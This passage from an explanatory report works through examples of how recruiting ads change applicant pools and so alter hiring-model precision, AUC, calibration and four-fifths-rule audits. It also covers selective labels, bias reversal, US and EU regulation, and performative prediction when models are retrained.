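Suppose the parcel company uses a screener, a model that passes or rejects each applicant. It correctly classifies 80% of qualified applicants and 80% of unqualified ones. An ad brings in 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 are qualified. The screener passes 160 of the qualified applicants (80% of 200) and 160 of the unqualified ones (20% of 800), so its precision is 160 ÷ 320, or 0.50.

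A broader ad then adds 1,000 applicants, of whom only 100 are qualified.

| | Original applicants | Added applicants | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Unqualified | 800 | 900 | 1,700 |
| Qualified people who pass | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Unqualified people who pass | 160 | 180 | 340 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.41 |

The screener still classifies 80% of qualified people and 80% of unqualified people correctly. Its precision fell because the base rate of qualified people fell from 20% to 15%, so there were more unqualified people for it to pass by mistake.

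The broader ad may still have been worth running, since it produced 80 more qualified people who pass. If the company interviews everyone who passes, it has to hold 260 extra interviews to find those 80, or a little over three per qualified person, compared with two before.

### AUC and the mix of applicants

Suppose the company has a ranker that sorts applicants into three bands. If hired, 10% of people in the low band would stay for 90 days, 30% in the middle band and 60% in the top band. The ranker predicts exactly these rates, so it is perfectly calibrated.

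The old ad brings in 1,000 applicants, with 400 in the low band, 300 in the middle and 300 at the top. Of these, 310 would stay (40 + 90 + 180) and 690 would leave (360 + 210 + 120). AUC is the share of stayer–leaver pairs in which the stayer scores higher, with a tie counting as half. There are 310 × 690 = 213,900 pairs, and the stayers win the following number of them:

- top band: 180 × (360 + 210 + ½ × 120) = 113,400
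- middle band: 90 × (360 + ½ × 210) = 41,850
- low band: 40 × (½ × 360) = 7,200

The total is 162,450, and 162,450 ÷ 213,900 gives an AUC of 0.76.

A new ad brings in 100 people in the low band, 800 in the middle and 100 at the top. People in each band stay as often as before, so the scores are still calibrated. The base rate is also still 31%, because 10 + 240 + 60 = 310. The stayers now win fewer pairs:

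- top band: 60 × (90 + 560 + ½ × 40) = 40,200
- middle band: 240 × (90 + ½ × 560) = 88,800
- low band: 10 × (½ × 90) = 450

The total is 129,450, which gives an AUC of 0.61. The ranker predicts each person's chances as well as it did before. But in 64% of the pairs, up from 26%, both people are now in the same band, and the ranker cannot distinguish between them.

Whether this matters depends on how many people the company needs. If it hires 40 people from the top band, it can expect 24 of them to stay under either ad. If it needs 200, with the old ad all of them come from the top band and 120 stay. With the new ad, only 100 come from the top band, so the other 100 come from the middle and 90 stay in total.

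### Which scores should hold steady

In the precision example, the screener's accuracy on each kind of person stayed the same, but the share of qualified people changed. In the AUC example, the link between score and outcome stayed the same, but the mix of scores changed. What stays the same may depend on the direction of cause and effect, as van Amsterdam (2024) argued in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*.

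A diagnostic model predicts a cause from its effects, such as a heart attack from chest pain. If a hospital starts to see more heart attacks, the symptoms of a heart attack don't change, so AUC should hold while calibration shifts. A prognostic model predicts an effect from its causes, such as a heart attack in the next ten years from age and cholesterol. If the patients get older, the risk at a given age doesn't change, so calibration should hold while AUC shifts.

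In hiring, a quiz that checks whether someone can already drive a forklift infers the skill from its effect on their answers. Predicting who will stay for 90 days from commuting distance and experience mostly means predicting an outcome from its causes. After a new ad, the company should therefore investigate if its retention ranker's calibration changes, but a change in AUC alone is no cause for alarm.

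To test the theory, van Amsterdam used 1,170 validation studies of 342 prediction models for heart disease. The variance of the change in AUC between the original study and the validation study was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. However, only 16 of the studies were of diagnostic models. The data also had no calibration figures, so half of the theory remains untested.

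An unchanged AUC also doesn't prove that a model's predictions are still valid. According to *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, AUC depends on both the mix of patients and the validity of the predictions. A more varied pool raises it, and weaker links between features and outcomes lower it. When both happened at once, a statistical test comparing AUCs wrongly indicated that the two populations were alike.

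### When an ad selects on hidden traits

In both examples the company could have noticed the change in its pool from its own records. Suppose instead that an ad promising quick cash brings in as many applicants in each band as the old ad did, but one in five in every band has another job starting next month, which the application form doesn't cover. This lowers the shares who would stay to 8%, 24% and 48%. Such selection on unobservables makes the ranker's predictions wrong in every band.

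| | Old ad | Ad that draws mostly middling applicants | Ad that draws stopgap applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants in the low, middle and top bands | 400, 300, 300 | 100, 800, 100 | 400, 300, 300 |
| Share who would stay, by band | 10%, 30%, 60% | 10%, 30%, 60% | 8%, 24%, 48% |
| Stayers that the ranker predicts | 310 | 310 | 310 |
| Actual stayers, if all were hired | 310 | 310 | 248 |
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
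| Stayers among 40 hires from the top band | 24 | 24 | 19 |

A company that watched only AUC would worry about the ad with mostly middling applicants, even though that ad doesn't reduce the number of good hires among forty. It would probably ignore the stopgap ad, which results in about five fewer good hires in every forty. AUC barely changes under the stopgap ad because the hidden trait is equally common in every band and doesn't change the order of the bands.

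Comparing the recorded features of old and new applicants would not help, because they are identical. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, shows that any monitor that works without outcomes has this limit. In its experiments, the link between features and outcomes changed in ten datasets while the features stayed the same. On nine of the ten, the monitor could hardly distinguish changed data from unchanged data, although the model's accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. Those changes were far more drastic than anything an ad is likely to cause, but the proof also covers milder ones.

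Real ads will usually change the applicant pool visibly in some way. An ad that attracts people who want summer work probably also attracts more students, and the company can see that from the forms. But a monitor would detect only that the pool has changed. It would give the same alert for the ad with mostly middling applicants, whose scores are still correct.

Concept shift, a change in the link between features and outcomes, is not rare. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites work by Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that concept shift was the main cause of lost performance across many real datasets.

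The company therefore has to wait for outcomes, and one round of forty hires is too few to settle the matter.

### Outcomes only for the people someone chose

Computing the AUCs above requires knowing which of all 1,000 applicants would have stayed, but the company knows this only for the people it hired. This is called the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the decision system that one wants to improve.

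The hiring rule alone can have a large effect on the ranker's AUC. With the old ad, the AUC among all applicants is 0.76. If the company hires only from the top band, every hire has the same score, so the AUC among hires is 0.50, no better than chance. If it hires everyone in the top two bands, the AUC among hires is 0.65.

Training a model on the people it selected can also give misleading results. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which the starting model accepts only one type of applicant, all of whom succeed. Refitting the model on those records pushes it to the most confident setting the example allows, because none of the records shows a failure.

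A common remedy in lending is "reject inference", in which the lender predicts the missing outcomes and treats the predictions as data. Kiefer and Larson explain in *Specification and Informational Issues in Credit Scoring* why this usually adds no information. At the parcel company, 28 of 40 hires stayed, which is 70% with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If the company assumes that 70% of the 560 rejected applicants would also have stayed, the estimate is still 70% but the apparent standard error shrinks to less than 2 points. Adding 30,000 local people who never applied, under the same assumption, would shrink it to 0.3 points, even though the company would still know the outcomes of only 40 people.

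### Hiring as Exploration

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) is the most detailed study of selective labels in hiring. It uses 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and about one in ten of the people they interviewed were offered a job and accepted it.

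Li and colleagues defined a good applicant as one the company would hire after an interview, so they had no outcome for anyone the recruiters had rejected. They had even less data on job performance, with ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period.

The researchers trained a model on the 2,617 people interviewed in 2016 and 2017. They then used two versions of it to choose interviewees from the 39,947 applicants of 2018 and 2019, selecting as many people as the recruiters had. The supervised version chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring version used the score

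predicted chance + 1.96 × *B*,

where *B* is larger for applicants whose features are unusual in the training data. Of two people with the same prediction, it prefers the one about whom the company knows less, because interviewing that person will teach it more. Both versions were updated after every 100 applicants, but only with people whom the recruiters had also interviewed, since nobody else had an outcome.

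To estimate how the models' other choices would have turned out, Li and colleagues used three methods:

- They looked only at people who had been interviewed. When the supervised model and a model of the recruiters' preferences disagreed, the company hired 17–20% of the supervised model's favourites and 5–8% of the recruiters'.
- They estimated outcomes for rejected applicants from interviewed people with similar records, by reweighting.
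- They used the fact that the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and that some recruiters were much more lenient than others. If recruiters could spot hidden strengths, the people who got past strict recruiters should have been hired more often than those who got past lenient ones. They were not.

| Who chose the interviewees | Share of interviewees hired | Share who were Black or Hispanic |
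|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Supervised model | 32% (estimated) | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27% (estimated) | 24.3% |

Both models apparently found more people whom the company would hire, but they had opposite effects on who got an interview. These estimates come from past records, so nobody has yet seen how the models' choices would work out in practice. The outcome is also the company's own hiring decision, which any bias among its interviewers would affect.

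The check on strict and lenient recruiters makes the estimates more credible because it suggests that recruiters did not act on hidden information, but it tests only what recruiters noticed. All 88,666 applicants had responded to the company's recruiting, so the study cannot show how the models would perform on people whom a different ad would attract.

In a simulation from the same study, Li and colleagues supposed that Black applicants steadily improved during 2018, until the company would have hired every one it interviewed. The exploring model soon selected many more of them. The supervised model took much longer to do so, because it selected so few Black applicants for interviews that it collected little evidence of the improvement. An employer could have the same problem after a recruiting ad attracts excellent people from a group that rarely applied before. If the old ranker passes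 over them, the company never obtains the outcomes that would correct the ranker.

### When past bias reverses

*Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that a model trained on biased decisions can reverse the bias, although people often assume it will repeat it. Suppose that two groups of applicants, A and B, have the same recorded features. In each group, half are reliable people with an 80% chance of staying and half are less reliable people with a 40% chance, so the average is 60%. The manager can tell from a conversation who is reliable, but does not write it down.

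The manager hires anyone from group A with at least a 40% chance, but is biased against group B and demands at least 60%. All of group A get jobs, and only the reliable half of group B do. What a model learns from these records depends on what the company trains it to predict:

| What the model predicts | Whose records it uses | Prediction for group A | Prediction for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a hired person stays | People hired | 60% | 80% |
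| Whether the manager hires someone | All applicants | 100% | 50% |
| Whether someone is hired and stays | All applicants | 60% | 40% |

The model that predicts retention among hires favours group B, the group the manager was biased against. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, and they prove that the harsher the manager is towards a group, the more the model favours it. The other two models inherit the manager's bias, because their training data include the manager's rejections as if they were facts about the applicants.

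The model's preference for group B is still an error, because it overestimates the group's retention by 20 points. The reversal also requires that the company have outcomes only for people it selected, and that the manager hold the group to a different standard and act on useful information missing from the records. The outcome must be recorded fairly, which would not be true if supervisors gave group B the worst shifts. The model must also have data on who belongs to the group or be able to infer it from other features. Otherwise, the effect may go either way.

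Rambachan and Roth tested the theory on records of police searches in New York from 2008 to 2013. They simulated different levels of bias by treating some searches as if they had never happened. As the simulated police became more biased against African Americans, models trained on the results of searches placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while models that predicted the search itself placed more.

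At the company Li and colleagues studied, the recruiters did not seem to act on hidden information, so one of the conditions for reversal was missing. The supervised model there reduced the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, even though it had been trained only on people who got an interview.

### What outreach makes worse

An ad can have the same effect as the biased manager. Suppose the parcel company's old ad discourages older workers, so only the reliable ones apply, and 80% of those hired stay. When the company rewrites the ad, less reliable older workers apply too. Retention among older hires falls to 60%, but the ranker still predicts 80%. The prediction is wrong because the old ad made the company's records unrepresentative, though the company may well blame the new ad or older workers in general. Something similar happened with recorded skills at Uber, where shorter lists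 of qualifications attracted women who were less skilled than those who had applied before. A company cannot correct for such differences in traits that nobody records.

Outreach also makes the problem of selective labels worse. When the number of jobs stays the same, extra applicants lower the share of the pool with a known outcome. More seriously, the ad may bring in people unlike anyone the company has hired, so the ranker's predictions for them rest on an assumption. In an example from Kiefer and Larson, a bank lends only to applicants at levels 1 to 11 on a risk scale. A reasonable-looking model fitted to those loans predicts that 5.2% of borrowers at level 12 would default, but the true figure is 4.1%. When the bank makes the same number of loans across levels 1 to 12, the prediction improves to 4.5%.

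A change in the mix of recorded features is easier to deal with because the company can see it. If the link between features and outcomes holds, the company can estimate what precision and AUC to expect in the new pool. The change can also alter the impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's), even if the ranker treats each applicant exactly as before.

In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) studied cases where the mix changes and outcomes are also missing. They used intensive-care records, which contain certain test results only for patients whose doctors ordered the tests. They estimated the error of a model fitted at one hospital when it was applied at three others with different patients. When they simulated the outcomes, so that they knew the true error, methods that corrected for only one problem could be badly off, and a method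 that corrected for both was the least biased.

That method assumes that outcomes are missing for reasons visible in the records, and that people with the same features have the same outcomes on average in both places. Ulichney and Coston point out that neither assumption can be tested directly from the data. When they broke either one in simulations, every method became more biased as the violation grew. A message that attracts people with different hidden traits breaks the second assumption, so an employer cannot rely on such a correction until it has tracked outcomes for some of the people who answered the new ad.

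## What happens to pass-rate audits when the pool changes?

Many audits of hiring tools rely on the impact ratio, which is one group's pass rate divided by the highest pass rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, which US enforcement agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, where a procedure disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group. Like precision and AUC, the ratio can change when an employer applies the same model to different people.

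### An ad that fails the audit

Suppose, with invented figures, that the parcel company's screener passes 30 of 100 women and 66 of 200 men. A new ad then brings in 100 more women, of whom 15 pass, while the men's figures stay the same.

| | Old ad | New ad |
|---|---|---|
| Women who apply | 100 | 200 |
| Women who pass | 30 | 45 |
| Women's pass rate | 30% | 22.5% |
| Men's pass rate | 33% | 33% |
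| Impact ratio | 0.91 | 0.68 |

The screener treats the first 100 women exactly as before, and 15 more women pass, but the company now fails the audit. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The usual test divides the difference between the two pass rates by its standard error, and a result of at least 1.96 is statistically significant. The result is 0.5 with the old ad and 2.3 with the new one.

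The ratio falls because the new women pass less often than those who already applied. At least 23 of the 100 new women would have to pass for the ratio to stay at 0.8. A company that cared only about the audit would therefore avoid ads that reach women with weaker applications.

In the reverse case, a language model makes the ad sound tougher, and 100 of the 200 women stay away, including 15 who would have passed. The ratio rises from 0.68 to 0.91, so the company passes the audit even though 15 fewer women get through.

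Sometimes the ratio doesn't change. If an ad put off 80 of the original 100 women, including 24 who would have passed, 30% of the remaining women would still pass. The ratio can also improve for reasons unrelated to women. If the new ad also attracted 200 more men, of whom only 20 passed, the men's rate would fall to 21.5%, just below the women's.

All these figures assume a fixed pass mark. If the company instead interviewed the top 96 applicants, newcomers would also take places from others.

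### Exceptions for an unusual pool

US regulators anticipated both cases. Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, and its *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how that law applies to AI selection tools.

The four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) has exceptions in both directions. A ratio below 0.8 may not amount to adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates "atypical of the normal pool of applicants from that group". A ratio above 0.8 may still amount to adverse impact if the employer's actions "discouraged applicants disproportionately" on grounds of race, sex or ethnic group.

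The parcel company might therefore escape blame for the ad that attracted more women, but perhaps not for the ad that put women off. Both arguments need evidence that a pass-rate audit doesn't collect. The audit has no record of the women who were put off and didn't apply. To show that a pool is atypical, the company also has to know what its normal pool looks like. That is fairly easy after a single campaign aimed at women, but much harder if a language model rewrites every ad, because then there is no normal ad.

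The scope section of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2016) does not count recruitment practices as selection procedures, so the ad has no ratio of its own.

### Whether the Guidelines still apply

The future of the Guidelines is uncertain. On 9 June 2026 the US Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion for the chair of the EEOC. The Office acknowledged that the Guidelines were still in effect but called them unconstitutional, arguing that they press employers to make decisions based on race. In its view, unequal results matter only as a sign of likely intentional discrimination, and most selection procedures are presumptively related to the job.

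Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) pointed out that the opinion does not have the force of law and that employers can still face liability for unequal results. But OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring rules.

The EEOC intends to rescind its version of the Guidelines. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency planned to take final action in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. On the agency's timetable, the Guidelines would still apply at the end of 2026, though such dates often slip. The EEOC also said rescission would not affect how other agencies apply them.

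After a rescission, private plaintiffs and state agencies could still sue, because Title VII itself bans practices with unjustified unequal effects. Some state laws may also require employers to keep collecting data on race and sex, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*. Employers would still risk a lawsuit over pass rates but would lose the EEOC's written exceptions for an unusual pool.

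### Whose applicants the audit covers

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers to have an independent auditor check automated hiring tools for bias and to publish a summary. The law sets no minimum impact ratio. The audit may pool a vendor's records of past applicants to several employers. Under the city's rules, an employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The parcel company could therefore rely on an audit that includes none of its own applicants when it starts using a screener, and then run an ad that attracts people quite different from those in the audit.

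*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* notes that the city's worked example appears to merge all the data, without separating positions or even employers, and shows how much merging can hide. It uses records of 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people sent to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. A single vendor, pymetrics, screened all of them. Applicants played online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and a model recommended those who scored above a fixed threshold.

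Across all positions combined, the software recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was therefore 0.90, which is above the threshold.

The researchers then examined each position separately, because under US rules, discrimination is assessed job by job. They counted adverse impact where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

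| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most successful group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

These shares are corrected for testing hundreds of positions at once, since some will look unfair by chance. Without the correction, the software had adverse impact on Black applicants in 17.6% of positions and on Asian applicants in 8.5%. The true extent may be greater, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race and the analysis excluded positions where too few did.

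The pass rates describe the people who applied to each position. Applicants sent only 1.24 applications each on average, so the pools for different positions were made up largely of different people. The vendor used 42 of its models for positions at more than one company. One of these models could have adverse impact at one employer and none at another only because their ads attracted different applicants. The researchers did not compare such cases or study the ads, and they had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job. A low ratio could therefore come from the model, the employer's outreach or both.

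That doesn't excuse the vendor. The applicants it didn't recommend were real, and most of them probably got no further, whatever led them to apply. But an employer that replaced its screener because of a low ratio might find the next one had the same problem with the same pool.

The study also found that the software rejected some people everywhere they applied. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. Both rates are higher than independent decisions would produce, partly because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days. When the researchers had 495 models score the same 939 people, at least 52 models recommended each person, so being rejected everywhere depended partly on which jobs a person had applied for.

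Repeated rejection may also discourage people from applying again, which would create a sampling loop and raise their groups' pass rates in later audits.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act covers outreach more directly. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* quotes its Annex III, which lists high-risk uses of AI. They include systems for recruiting or selecting people, "in particular to place targeted job advertisements", to filter applications and to evaluate candidates. Placing an ad means deciding who sees it, and the annex does not mention a language model that only writes the text. Such a model might still count as a recruitment system, depending on interpretation, because "in particular" introduces examples.

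Article 15 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the inputs to later operations. This duty would seem to cover a ranker that the parcel company kept refitting on its own hires. It would not cover a fixed ranker, even if a new ad completely changed the pool of people it scored.

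The paper gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which providers and users of high-risk systems must comply. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, so employers may not have to comply yet.

### Auditing a step or the whole pipeline

An auditor can calculate the ratio for the screener alone or for the whole process from application to hiring. US law has elements of both approaches. Under the Guidelines, agencies usually start with the total selection process and examine single components in particular circumstances. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of a height requirement that courts have already found unrelated to the job. Title VII, by contrast, requires a plaintiff to show that a "particular employment practice" caused the disparity. The Office of Legal Counsel insists on this requirement,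 partly because an employer cannot defend a practice that nobody has identified.

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court gave another reason to audit individual steps. A state agency had used a written test that Black candidates passed at about 68% of the white rate, but then promoted a larger share of Black than of white candidates. An audit of only the final promotion rates would have missed the disparity on the test. The Court ruled that those rates did not excuse the test, because the people who failed it never got a chance at promotion.

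The drawback of auditing one step is that its ratio depends on every earlier step, including the ad. The parcel company could argue that the new ad caused the drop from 0.91 to 0.68, since the screener had not changed. A woman whom the screener rejected could reply that the test was already unsuitable and the ad only brought her to it. The ratio cannot show which of them is right, so the company would need evidence that the screener's score predicts how well women in the new pool do the job.

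Including the ad in the audit requires an estimate of how many people could have applied. Suppose that 4,000 women and 5,000 men in the district could do night work. The ratio for the whole path from the local population to a pass is then the product of the ratios at each step:

(women's application rate ÷ men's) × (women's pass rate ÷ men's).

| | Old ad | New ad |
|---|---|---|
| Application ratio | 0.63 | 1.25 |
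| Pass ratio | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Ratio from population to pass | 0.57 | 0.85 |

The screener's ratio gets worse, but the combined ratio improves. A woman in the district is now 85% as likely as a man to apply and pass, up from 57%.

The combined figure is also easier to manipulate, because the company has to decide who could have applied. If it counted 5,000 women instead of 4,000, the final ratio would be 0.68, and the company would fail the test instead of passing. The Supreme Court has been wary of such comparisons. In a 1989 case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, which the Office of Legal Counsel cites, it rejected a claim that relied on the difference in racial mix between two parts of the workforce, without evidence that a specific practice had caused that difference.

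An employer that uses AI to write its ads should first check the screener's ratio for each position, because that ratio concerns people the company turned away. The combined ratio can then help explain a sudden change. If the application ratio moved in the same month as the pass ratio, the company should look at the ad before deciding whether the model is at fault.

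## What happens when models are retrained on the people they attracted?

When an employer's applicant pool changes, the usual remedy is to retrain the ranking model on the newest records. If the employer's own ads and scores shaped those records, the retrained model may change the pool again. The theory of this feedback loop, called performative prediction, consists almost entirely of mathematics and simulations, so it can show what would make the loop stabilize or diverge, but not how real applicants respond.

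### A model that changes its own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) founded the field. In its opening example, a bank predicts that an applicant will probably default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Most of machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, *D*(*θ*), which gives the distribution of features and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters *θ*. The parameters are the numbers that determine how the model behaves. For the parcel company, *D*(*θ*) would describe who applies when the company runs a particular ad or ranker, and who stays for 90 days.

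If ℓ(*z*; *θ*) is the model's loss (the size of its error) on a person *z*, the main definitions are:

- Performative risk, PR(*θ*), is the average of ℓ(*z*; *θ*) over people drawn from *D*(*θ*). It measures a model on the data that the model itself brings about.
- A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all models.
- A performatively stable model has the lowest average loss of all models on its own data. Refitting it on those data gives the same model back.

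Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never contradict it. Another model might do better once in use, but the company couldn't tell that from these data.

The framework compares one model with another. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework has no case in which nobody deploys a model, so it cannot define the effect of deploying a model rather than none. To ask whether AI-written ads changed its pool, the parcel company would have to add its old ads to the map as one more option.

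### An ad that quotes its own applicants

In this invented example, each of the company's ads quotes the average experience of the previous round's applicants. A higher figure puts off beginners, so the next applicants average 2 years plus 0.5 times the figure quoted. The first ad quotes no figure, which counts as zero, so its applicants average 2 years. The second ad quotes 2 years, so its applicants average 3. The table also shows what happens if the multiplier is 1 or 1.5.

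| Average experience | Multiplier 0.5 | Multiplier 1 | Multiplier 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Round 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Round 3 | 3.5 | 6 | 9.5 |
| Round 4 | 3.75 | 8 | 16.25 |
| Gap between quoted and actual figure in round 4 | 0.25 | 2 | 6.75 |
| Later rounds | Approaches 4 | Rises by 2 each time | Rises faster and faster |

With a multiplier of 0.5, the average approaches 4 years, the stable point, because 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. If we treat each quoted figure as a prediction of the next pool's average, the error shrinks from 1 year to 0.5 and then 0.25. A company that tracked only this error would think its tool was improving. But the average has drifted towards twice its starting level, although the labour market has not changed and nobody decided to recruit more experienced people.

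With a multiplier of 1, there is no stable point, because no number equals itself plus two. The error stays at 2 years however often the company updates the ad. With a multiplier of 1.5, the error grows with each update.

Night-shift sorters can't average 16 years of experience for long, so in practice the response would flatten. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount a 1950s result by Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon. If an outcome has upper and lower limits and responds continuously to a published prediction, there is at least one prediction that would come true if published. The experience described in the runaway ad would probably stop rising near the upper limit, where the ad would correctly describe a pool of veterans.

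The feedback can also be negative. If experienced workers took a high figure as a sign of tough competition and stayed away, the multiplier might be −0.5, and the averages would be 2, 1, 1.5, 1.25 and so on, settling at about 1.33. With a multiplier of −1, the averages would alternate between 2 and 0 indefinitely.

### The condition for settling

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

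*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

- Sensitivity, *ε*, is how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. They measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one would have to shift people to turn one distribution into the other.
- Strong convexity, *γ*, is how sharply the loss curves upwards on either side of its minimum. With a sharper curve, a given change in the data moves the best model less.
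- Smoothness, *β*, limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss, and so how hard it can push the model in a new direction.

The proof shows that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most *εβ*/*γ*, so the distance shrinks every round if that factor is below 1. In the experience example, the loss is the squared difference between an applicant's experience and the quoted figure, so *γ* and *β* are both 2 and the factor is just *ε*. The ad's sensitivity, *ε*, is 0.5, and the distance from the stable point does halve each round, from 2 years to 1 to 0.5.

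Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions fails. In one counterexample, the loss is convex but not strongly convex, and the model's parameter alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the model influences the data. Perdomo and colleagues also ran simulations that started from real credit records, but they had to assume how borrowers would change features such as their number of credit lines.

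### Stable but not best

In the experience example, the stable figure is also the optimal one, but it would not be if the pool became more varied as its average rose. Suppose the variance of applicants' experience equals the quoted figure. The average squared error is then that variance plus the square of the gap between the quoted figure and the true average.

If the ad quotes 4, the applicants average 4 with a variance of 4, so the performative risk is 4 + 0 = 4. If it quotes 2, they average 3 with a variance of 2, so the risk is 2 + 1 = 3. Quoting 2 is optimal because it attracts people who are more alike, even though the figure is a year below their average. It is not stable, because a company that refitted would replace the 2 with a 3 and move closer to 4 with each further refit.

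Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide such a change into learning, which means fitting the present data better, and steering, which means changing the data so that it is easier to predict. Switching from 4 to 2 raises the error on the present pool from 4 to 8, so it fails as learning. The pool then changes, and this steering lowers the error from 8 to 3. An employer that compares ads by how well its model predicts the people they attract could therefore end up choosing the ad with the narrowest audience.

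Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together if the model has little influence and the loss is well behaved. Without such conditions, they can be far apart. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reports that in some extreme cases the stable model has the highest performative risk of all. Repeated retraining may therefore settle on a bad model.

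An optimal model is also much harder to recognise than a stable one. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that anyone can check stability by refitting a model on the data it produced, but checking optimality requires knowing what data every other model would have produced.

### When the response jumps

A small change in a model can cause a sudden change in the data if someone uses a cutoff on its predictions to make decisions. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from public schools in Wisconsin, where students' chances of graduating jump if a model's prediction puts them just below the cutoff for extra help.

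Suppose the parcel company's writer adds "experience essential" to the ad whenever the predicted average is below 4 years' experience, and the next applicants average 5. Otherwise it leaves the phrase out, and they average 3. If the company predicts each pool's average from the previous pool, the averages keep alternating between 5 and 3, because no prediction can match the average that results from it.

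Farina and Perdomo get around this by letting the company choose at random among the models it has used so far. They measure a training method by its regret, which is its total extra loss compared with the best single model in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the random mixture of past models becomes stable, however people respond to the models. Ordinary methods such as gradient descent meet this requirement when the loss is convex.

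In the example, the company could predict each pool from the average of all past pools. Its prediction would soon stay close to 4, and no single fixed prediction would have done much better over the whole record. But the pool would still jump between 3 and 5. Stability in this sense means only that the company has no reason to refit.

### A writer and a screener

When an employer uses one model to write ads and another to score applicants, the applicant pool depends on both. It is drawn from a distribution *D*(*φ*, *θ*), where *φ* is the writer's parameters and *θ* is the screener's. The writer influences who reads on and applies, and the screener influences who applies next time, because people hear whom the company turns down. A pair of models is stable if neither could do better on the data the pair produces while the other stayed the same.

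*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest published results. It covers several decision-makers, each with its own model, loss and data, where each one's data depend on everyone's models. Retraining converges if the sum of (*εβ*/*γ*)² over all the decision-makers is less than 1.

Two models can therefore be safe to retrain separately but not together, and testing each on its own would miss the problem. Suppose the ad quotes a typical level of experience and the screener favours applicants near a benchmark. The next average is 2 years plus 0.6 times the quoted figure plus 0.6 times the benchmark. If the company updates only the ad and leaves the benchmark at 2 years, the average settles at 8 years. If it updates both figures to the latest average, each new average is 2 years plus 1.2 times the last one, so the average rises by more each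 round. Narang and colleagues' condition also gives 1.2 here, which is above the limit.

Their examples are rival firms, such as mapping apps whose forecasts jointly affect traffic, but the mathematics does not require rivalry, so it would also cover a writer and a screener at one company if both met the conditions. Farina and Perdomo's result on mixtures also extends to several players, however strongly they influence one another.

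Neither result deals with selective labels. One could treat the hires' records as the screener's data, but then a stable pair would be the best fit only to the people hired. Narang and colleagues also assume that losses are convex, which is not true of large language models, and that all players can see the models. No published analysis appears to put a message writer and a screener in the same pipeline.

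### People who join and leave

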